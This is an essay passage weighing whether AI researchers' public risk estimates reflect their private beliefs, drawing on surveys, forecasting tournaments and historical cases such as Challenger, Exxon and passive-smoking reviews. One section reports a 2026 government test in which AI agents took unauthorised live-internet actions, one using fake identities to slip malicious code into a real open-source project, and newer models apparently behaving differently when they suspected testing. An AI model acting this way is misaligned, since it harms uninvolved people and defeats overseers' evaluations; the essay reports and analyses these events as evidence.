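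That still wouldn't show whether good arguments or social pressure had persuaded them. The researchers could follow people who later left the field, since a belief that depended on the job might fade afterwards. But a belief that lasted could have come from either arguments or pressure. In the courtroom experiments Engel and Glöckner described, people's bias outlasted the roles that caused it.

### Kuran's theory of private and public opinion

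All of this assumes that people say what they think. The economist Timur Kuran explained why they often don't in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), which popularized the term "preference falsification". He argued that people deciding what to say in public consider the effect on the outcome, the effect on their reputation and the satisfaction of being honest. One person's voice rarely changes the outcome, so the choice is usually between reputation and honesty. Everyone who chooses reputation makes the hidden opinion look rarer, which makes honesty riskier to the next person's reputation.

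Small differences in people's willingness to speak can then have large effects. Ten researchers might all be privately afraid of AI. If the first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, all ten end up speaking. But if the second researcher is slightly more timid and waits for two colleagues, only the first speaks, and to an outsider the other nine seem calm and the first seems eccentric. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

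The week after Coxon's resignation looks like such a cascade. In *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Zeteo collected warnings from nine current or former lab employees over about 72 hours and asked why they hadn't spoken sooner. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote of being willing to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival.

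But 1,171 lab employees had already spoken out in July 2026, when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Kuran's silent majority lacks common knowledge because its members don't know how many others agree.

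The July statement didn't mention extinction, so the main change between July and September was that some employees spoke more bluntly. This fits Coxon's claim that senior people soften their language for the press. It also fits the simpler explanation that replies to a viral post about extinction will naturally be about extinction.

A signature on the July statement is also weaker evidence of private belief than it seems. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Employees of these companies didn't need much courage to sign, since they were agreeing with their bosses, and those who thought the statement exaggerated may have had a reason to sign anyway.

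### What researchers say off the record

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is the best-known case of someone leaving an AI company to speak about the dangers of AI. He said he wanted to do so without having to consider how his words affected Google. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, and that at 75 he was ready to retire.

Hinton's public statements did become more specific after he left Google. In March 2023, while still there, he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and he wouldn't go further. He later put the chance at between 10% and 50%, according to Alexander. The two answers are compatible, so the first was tact rather than falsification, but the public learned much less from it. His opinions were also changing quickly that spring, which could explain some of the difference. Some other former employees, such as those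 who accepted OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, had less freedom to speak than Hinton.

Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the AI community in San Francisco, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she had interviewed lab researchers off the record, for an hour each, about how hopeful or worried they were. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Sun describes a "quiet consensus" that AI will soon displace large numbers of workers, and says it is "not an uncommon belief" at the labs that AI has about a 10% chance of killing everybody.

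Those fears are similar to what the labs' leaders say in public. Sun points out that executives spoke on the record for years about the risks. Her interviews are therefore evidence against the theory that lab staff privately laugh at the warnings, and they give little support to the idea that the labs are hiding a much greater fear.

Sun found a bigger difference between public and private talk about whether humans should stay in control. A few influential people told her privately that they didn't much mind either way. One was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be running things. Sun says such views are uncommon, but anyone who holds them has an obvious reason to keep quiet in public.

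Sun's interviews were off the record, so nobody can check them, and she didn't report how many people expressed each view. Some of the researchers were her friends. People may not say exactly what they think even when speaking privately to a writer, and Sun accepts that some of the more extreme talk she hears in Silicon Valley is edgy humour.

### Named and anonymous estimates

If people hide their fear, they should give higher estimates anonymously than under their own names, but the available figures don't show this. Like Hubinger, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Kokotajlo says about 80%. The anonymous researchers in Grace's survey gave a median of 5% in 2023.

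That comparison is unfair because people with alarming estimates are more likely to volunteer them and to interest reporters. It is better to compare similar people. Sun often heard 10% from lab researchers in private, which is close to what Hubinger and Nanda say in public. At the summit, where answers were published without names, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, a range that includes the public estimates of well-known people in the field.

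In a forum discussion of an earlier anonymous survey of AI risk researchers, a commenter pointed out that three previous anonymous surveys had much lower average estimates. If anonymity encouraged people to admit to high estimates, those surveys should have produced them too. The choice of respondents seems to have mattered far more than anonymity.

These comparisons are too crude to rule out a small gap, and they can't show whether the labs let only certain people speak. One forum commenter guessed that large companies let employees talk to journalists if the company trusts them not to say anything that would make an embarrassing headline. Amplifying those employees would make the staff as a whole sound calmer than they are.

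### Pressure to hide fear and pressure to hide doubt

Where people work affects which opinions about AI risk they have reason to hide. Sun says that "doomer" has become a low-status label among start-ups and venture capitalists, and an effective insult in Washington. Journalists also mock colleagues who take existential risk seriously. The label is less damaging inside the frontier labs, where many people would accept it as a description of themselves.

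Academics may say less than they believe out of scientific caution, a more respectable reason than fear of ridicule or of losing their funding. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name for promising too much. Researchers responded by emphasising rigorous results over predictions. Academics who follow that norm keep their forecasts private without misrepresenting anything. The essay adds that some researchers, when asked, say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon, yet seem to live as they did before. A survey may miss such beliefs unless it asks for a forecast directly.

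In the labs and the safety field, the pressure could discourage people from voicing doubts about AI risk. Sun suggests that an executive who doesn't care much about safety might pretend to, because the best researchers do care and might otherwise work elsewhere. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* spoke to 17 safety experts in 2024 and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. The interviewer writes that many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

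The summit's results suggest the same thing. When asked where the field should put more or fewer resources, the leaders favoured putting very slightly fewer into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger for which the field is best known. The average answer was −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2, and nearly all of the tilt came from people who expect AGI relatively late. One critic found the question confusing. An outsider who read only the field's public warnings would probably think its members agreed more than they do. But neither result shows that anyone had lied about their doubts, since they may never have been asked about them.

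Researchers were eventually able to compare the oil company Exxon's private climate forecasts with its public statements. Nobody seems to have done the same for a frontier lab's estimates of AI risk, but a list experiment could measure what staff privately believe without leaked documents. A random half of a lab's staff would see four ordinary statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, such as "AI will probably cause a catastrophe". If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of staff would believe the fifth, and nobody could tell which individuals they were.

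The researchers could then ask another random group the same question openly, with names attached. If only 20% agreed, about half of the believers would be hiding their fear. They could measure hidden doubt the same way by replacing the fifth statement with "the danger from AI is greatly exaggerated."

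## How optimists and pessimists read the same AI developments

Even when optimists and pessimists say what they really think, new evidence about AI may not bring their estimates closer together if people readily accept evidence that fits their view and examine contrary evidence harshly. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and in theory it can make both sides more confident after they see the same mixed evidence.

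### The death penalty experiment

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested this in 1979 on 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read two invented studies on whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted it, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Half the students read that the before-and-after study had found deterrence and the neighbouring-states study had not. For the other half, the experimenters swapped the results.

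Students tended to think the study they agreed with was better done, whichever method it used. After reading evidence for both sides, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both said they held their original views more strongly.

The finding about how people judge evidence has held up better than the finding that their opinions move apart. Lord and colleagues asked students how their opinions had changed, which is less reliable than measuring opinions before and after. Every student also read both studies, so the experiment couldn't show what either one did alone. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later repeated it with more people and randomly varied which evidence each person read. Supporters and opponents moved in the same direction, towards the evidence, if they moved at all. Coppock reports the same pattern for many other political subjects in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022).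 People may dislike a piece of evidence and still shift slightly towards it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes research in which even believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds when someone answered their particular reasons.

Two people can shift their beliefs in the same direction and still end up further apart. Suppose a sceptic with a p(doom) of 5% and a worried colleague with one of 50% read the same alarming test report, and go to 6% and 55%. Both have multiplied their odds by about 1.2, so they have given the report about the same weight. But the gap between them has widened from 45 points to 49, and an onlooker might think they had polarised.

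### Eight weeks of debate

The most thorough attempt to bring the two camps together took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

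| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes at least one of several terrible outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

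In the first two rows, "catastrophe" means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A prosperous world in which people had permanently lost control to AI would not have counted as one.

The two groups barely converged, and some of the movement had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

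Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

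The institute gives an example of a question that would count as fairly informative. A concerned participant at 25% thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Her average future estimate is therefore:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average of the risk estimates a pessimist expects to hold after the news has to equal her present estimate, because if she expected the news to lower it on average, she should lower it now. The same is true of a sceptic's. The institute points out that if people could expect one question to settle most of a large disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

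The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research. Neither group expected near-term economic effects or most advances in AI's abilities to change their minds much. A sceptic who is unmoved by a new benchmark record is therefore not necessarily ignoring evidence, since sceptics said in 2023 that such records would matter little to them.

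Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that cleverer species, such as humans, have often wiped out less clever ones. The institute leaves open how much motives also contributed. Staff at Open Philanthropy (which funded the project) and people in effective altruism had recommended many of the concerned participants, who therefore probably worked in a field that depends on the danger. The superforecasters had no obvious income at stake, though they may have wanted to protect a reputation for level-headedness. The median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2, while the median concerned participant's fell by a factor of 1.3. The sceptics should have moved further than the concerned group if having a stake were the main thing that made people stubborn.

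Both groups thought a change of mind among their own peers would be one of the most informative events. The institute thinks the more likely explanation is that people would take a trusted colleague's conversion as a sign of important new information, though loyalty could also explain it.

### Forecasts that have come due

Sceptics and worried experts made short-term forecasts, some of which can now be checked against events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

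The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI. Across four tests of AI's abilities, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%.

Experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters because they tend to be optimistic about the speed of progress in their own field. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Such optimism makes forecasts more accurate when a technology advances quickly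 and less accurate when it stalls. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought AI was. So far, neither people who are worried about AI nor people who aren't have much reason to claim that better forecasters agree with them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel shows whether people revised their views after these surprises. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved in the same direction, and the group that had expected less change moved further, as one would hope if they were learning from evidence.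 But the ratings don't measure danger, and most people in both groups expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether earlier revisions were genuine, because forecasters have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away. The panel's experts gave a median date of 2050, 24 years away.

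In another survey in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert said 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one that deadly could happen, and others were less confident of that. So two people could agree about how fast AI is improving but disagree about the risk because they disagree about whether governments will act in time.

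### What readings, a lecture and a podcast reveal

To test whether a short text could change experts' minds, Field asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a randomly chosen passage. Three of the passages were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

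Field suggests that people may be defensive about their views. But only 87 people continued after the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Experts may also have met the arguments before, and a passage that takes under five minutes to read gives them little reason to change their minds. Some did scrutinise the warnings, and one complained that an author was extrapolating "naively from a graph". Field didn't give anyone a reassuring essay with an equally simple graph, so we can't tell whether that reader would have criticised it less.

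A lecture at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence threatens extinction, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated, and questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger than it was.

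Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Resistance to unwelcome arguments could produce this pattern, but so could newcomers having more to learn. People's earlier estimates didn't predict who would change, which counts slightly against biased assimilation. However, this self-selected audience included few sceptics. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who helped to write the study.

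Public arguments show more precisely where optimists and pessimists disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. It paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement. On average, 40.1% of these premises were about causes, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were current facts and only 11.1% were about values. Facts made up nearly 39% of all the premises, so the guests talked about facts much more than they disagreed about them.

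The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems available to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that AI will keep modifying itself and that people will get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

Koçak and colleagues studied what people said in public and make no claim about why they said it. Causes and forecasts are harder to check than current facts, which leaves more room for the motivated reasoning that Kunda described. The results are therefore consistent with honest disagreement about how AI works and with motivated reasoning on both sides.

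### What would show bias

Unbiased people with different prior beliefs can also read the same report differently, so disagreement over a new development isn't enough to show bias. Better evidence would be that people scrutinise unwelcome results more than welcome ones. Both camps could judge the design of a safety test before anyone ran it. A sceptic who approved the design and then called it worthless because the result was alarming would look biased, as would a worried researcher who did the same because the result was reassuring. Even an unbiased person may look harder at a surprising result, so a fair comparison would use welcome and unwelcome results that surprise the person equally.

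Another sign would be someone reinterpreting a prediction after the event. If someone says a certain result would change their mind, and that result occurs, they should either change their mind or say what was wrong with the original prediction. This test works only for people who have committed themselves in advance, and few public figures in either camp have.

### The July test in which a model attacked a real project

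In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake identities to get the code approved.

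The concerned camp saw this as close to what the theory of instrumental convergence had predicted, since an agent with a harmless assignment had used deception to complete it. Anthropic had an interest in playing the incident down, but in its October assessment it called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

A sceptic can point out that the institute deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters against cyber misuse for the test, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. LeCun had similarly blamed badly designed sandboxes for the attack on Hugging Face. On this reading, the July test revealed careless engineering, which engineers can fix.

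The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, makes it harder to treat the attack as a misunderstanding. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. It often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The model may still have suspected a simulation, but a sceptic who blames only the test's conditions should explain why telling it the target was real made no difference.

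The follow-up also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. Pessimists may suspect that these models have learned to behave when watched. That suspicion is reasonable because the models did mention being tested, but if pessimists also treat more attacks as evidence of danger, no result could count as good news. They should therefore make a prediction that could fail, such as that the newer models will attack more often when the scenario contains no clues that it is a test. If the models don't, pessimists should become less worried.

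Neither camp had predicted this exact event. The sceptics of 2023 said that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would change their views, and an agent deceiving a stranger at least partly qualifies. But it differs from an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, so a sceptic could honestly say that the agreed crux remains open. The panel's estimates of catastrophic risk date from before the test, and nobody seems to have asked the 22 participants again. Doing so would show whether the sceptics changed their views as they said they would.

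### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

METR, which takes no money from AI companies, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

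METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company trying to impress investors with its speed would have been unlikely to understate it, which is evidence against the hype a sceptic might suspect because Anthropic was about to sell shares.

People already disagreed about what such a finding would mean before METR made it. Some expected a future acceleration to transform the economy, while others doubted its effects would be so dramatic, so METR (2025) surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters about it.

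Five days after the November estimate, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

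This large revision need not be an overreaction. The end of 2028 was about 26 months away. If progress is twice as fast, 26 months' worth will take 13 months, which brings the date to December 2027. But if the earlier forecast already allowed for some acceleration, this calculation counts the same speed-up twice. It also assumes that faster progress on well-specified tasks at one company means equally fast progress towards replacing the best researchers.

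The authors' record somewhat supports their technical judgment. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Kokotajlo, one of the group's founders, wrote in 2021. The technical predictions largely came true, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves as they reason, but the predictions about politics and culture mostly did not. Since a catastrophe would depend partly on how governments respond, this record supports the authors' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive more than their forecasts of what will happen next.

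Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day as the AI Futures update. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

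Before the latest progress, Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness and that institutions adopt new technology slowly. It would therefore be unfair to call this an excuse invented to explain that progress away. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where Narayanan and Kapoor also expect fast progress, so it gives them little reason to change their conclusion.

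Both groups have left some room to reinterpret events. If no AI can replace the best researchers by the end of 2027, the AI Futures authors could say that development was deliberately slowed, unless they specify beforehand how large a slowdown would count. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could respond to any new success by saying that the task was checkable after all. They could prevent this by naming some open-ended tasks now and specifying how much progress on them would show that the chasm was closing.

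## What incentives did to expert judgment of earlier risks

Nobody can check most forecasts of catastrophe from AI yet. Older disputes about risk are easier to judge because we know how they turned out. In some, researchers have also read the experts' private memos or looked up what the experts did with their own money.

### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

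Feynman also collected estimates of how likely the main engines were to fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |

Groups with more at stake in the shuttle's reputation gave lower estimates, as one would expect if interests shaped the estimates. But there are only four, some from informal interviews, and the groups also knew different things.

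The engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of losing the shuttle on each flight was far closer to the truth than the estimate of 1 in 100,000. The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of them with their crews. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers were right, and about one in a million if the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, which would make their figure a strategic statement. He thought they may instead have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

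Richard Feynman's account of NASA's safety reviews helps explain how officials could sincerely believe the shuttle was safe. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The rings were not designed to erode. But in a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep as the worst erosion, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three".

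The rules for the engines' turbine blades loosened in a similar way. At first, NASA approved an engine for a given running time only if two others had run for twice as long without failing. After cracks appeared in some blades, it approved blades for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. Some people then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke. Each change had a plausible argument behind it, and according to Kunda's theory, people need such arguments before they can believe what suits them.

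Feynman found one part of the programme where this hadn't happened. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as if it were a customer trying to find faults. The programmers treated any error it found as very serious, and it had found only about six. The software team worked for the same agency under the same pressure to launch, so the adversarial testing probably explains the difference. It also helped that software can be run thousands of times without destroying anything. Managers had still suggested cutting the tests because the software had done so well.

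### Reviews of passive smoking

Tobacco companies stood to lose customers if breathing other people's smoke was harmful. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the research, published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

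BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. That figure is a ratio of odds, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. The odds were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94, which falls to 88 after adjusting for article quality and other differences. Both groups were reviewing the same body of research, but 94% of the authors with ties found no harm, compared with 13% of the others, so those with ties were about seven times as likely to do so.

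The difference could exist even if money changed no one's mind. Since 13% of authors without ties also thought passive smoking harmless, a company could have looked for people like them and paid them to write. Internal documents that came out in later lawsuits describe the industry doing much the same, recruiting scientists who would question the evidence. This recruitment and funding could therefore have produced most of the gap, though some authors who kept taking the money may also have persuaded themselves that passive smoking was harmless.

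Readers had little chance of noticing, because three quarters of the articles didn't say who had funded them. A doctor who read several reviews and found them evenly divided might have concluded that scientists were evenly divided too.

### What Exxon's scientists and executives said

Exxon's scientists also worked for a company with a lot to lose, but their forecasts of global warming were good. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, gathered every known projection that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Of the 16 projections, 12 came from models that the scientists had built or run themselves. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with later temperatures, depending on how they are counted. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade,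 compared with 0.19°C for those of academic and government scientists.

The company's scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

Exxon told the public that climate science was more uncertain than its own scientists had found. An internal memo of 1988 set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven" models or on speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Yet the company scientists' projections had a margin of error of about 21%, not much wider than the 16% for independent academics, and the scientists never suggested that the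 warming might not happen.

The memo makes this an unusually clear case of a company making statements for strategic reasons. It is harder to tell what Raymond himself believed. Scientists made the forecasts and executives issued the denials, and an executive might sincerely decide that his scientists' models are worthless, much as NASA's managers may have dismissed their engineers' estimates.

The same interest did not spoil the scientists' work, partly because they usually built their models with academics. Five of the twelve documents that contain the projections are peer-reviewed papers. The company also had a use for accurate forecasts, even if it profited from public doubt, because it had to plan for the coming decades.

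Supran and colleagues disclose commitments of their own. Two of the three have given expert input to lawsuits over the fossil fuel industry's conduct and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their fossil fuel shares. The team also had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that had publicly condemned Exxon. These commitments matter less because readers don't have to rely on the team's judgment and can compare old forecasts with temperature records themselves.

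### The homes that mortgage traders bought

After the American housing market collapsed in 2007 and 2008, many people suspected that the bankers who had packaged and sold home loans had known it would. If so, they had good reason to keep their own money out of housing. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked up the property records of 400 mid-level staff in mortgage securitisation, the business of pooling loans and selling claims on the repayments. For comparison, they also looked up those of 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law.

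| | Securitisation staff | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes bought, or moves to a costlier home, per 100 homeowners in 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Return from trading homes, compared with keeping the homes they had in 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

After adjusting for age and similar differences, Cheng and colleagues found that the securitisation staff had bought significantly more homes than the stock analysts in 2005 and had done significantly worse on housing over the decade. The differences between the securitisation staff and the lawyers could have been due to chance. Neither comparison suggests that the securitisation staff saw the crash coming.

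Staff at firms that sold the securities did worse with their own homes than staff at firms that bought them, by about 6 percentage points. We would expect the opposite if the sellers had knowingly passed their worst products to the buyers. The sellers seem to have believed in the housing market more than their customers did.

We can't tell from the study whether selling the securities made people optimistic about housing or whether optimists chose that career. Securitisation staff may also have bought houses because their incomes rose sharply during the boom. That is partly why Cheng and colleagues compared them with stock analysts, whose pay had also risen, though by less. The researchers also couldn't see anyone's full finances, so some of the securitisation staff might have bet against housing in other ways.

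The purchases also don't show what the staff thought of the riskiest loans. Later lawsuits turned up emails in which people in the industry called some of their own products garbage. A trader could think a particular bundle of loans was bad and still expect house prices in general to keep rising. That trader would have been deceiving customers about the product but sincerely mistaken about the wider danger.

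A second home is better evidence of its buyer's beliefs than AI lab employees' shares are of theirs, because the buyer did not receive the home as pay and was free to sell it.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In these four cases, the convenient belief was that the danger was small. The World Health Organization (WHO) was accused of the opposite bias, overstating the danger, after it declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009. Its declaration triggered contracts under which governments had agreed to buy vaccine. The new virus, H1N1, then killed far fewer people than experts had feared, and governments were left with billions of dollars' worth of unused drugs.

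Cohen and Carter (2010) reported in *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* that three experts who wrote parts of WHO's 2004 pandemic guidance had ties to drug companies. One of them, Fred Hayden, wrote the advice on antiviral drugs, which told countries considering them to stockpile in advance. He confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO swine flu advisors had links to drug companies* (2010) put Tamiflu orders since 2004 at more than $10 billion.

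WHO didn't disclose these ties in the guidance. In 2009 it also kept secret the names of nearly all members of the emergency committee advising it on the pandemic. WHO denied that commercial interests had played any part, "not for one second" (Medical Xpress, 2010).

An outside panel led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, investigated the matter for more than a year. In its report, published by WHO as *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the panel criticised WHO for handling conflicts of interest badly. Five members of the emergency committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts, which WHO published only after the pandemic was over. But the panel found no evidence that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions.

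The panel had good reasons to think that an unbiased expert would have been alarmed in spring 2009. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died, and many of the patients were young. That August, the US president's science advisers described a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, which turned out to be about five times too high. WHO also waited until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions before it declared a pandemic, whereas an organisation trying to trigger vaccine contracts would have declared one sooner.

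The panel thought the critics had overlooked another motive, the conviction in public health that it is better to err on the side of safety. Cohen and Carter report an example from a different agency, the US drug regulator. In 1999, its advisers voted 13 to 4 against approving Relenza, a rival of Tamiflu, because it seemed to do so little. Managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, who had analysed the data for the regulator, said the managers wanted a drug available if a pandemic came, and that the approval "wasn't a scientific decision". If he is right, a wish to be prepared can distort a judgment about a drug without anyone being paid.

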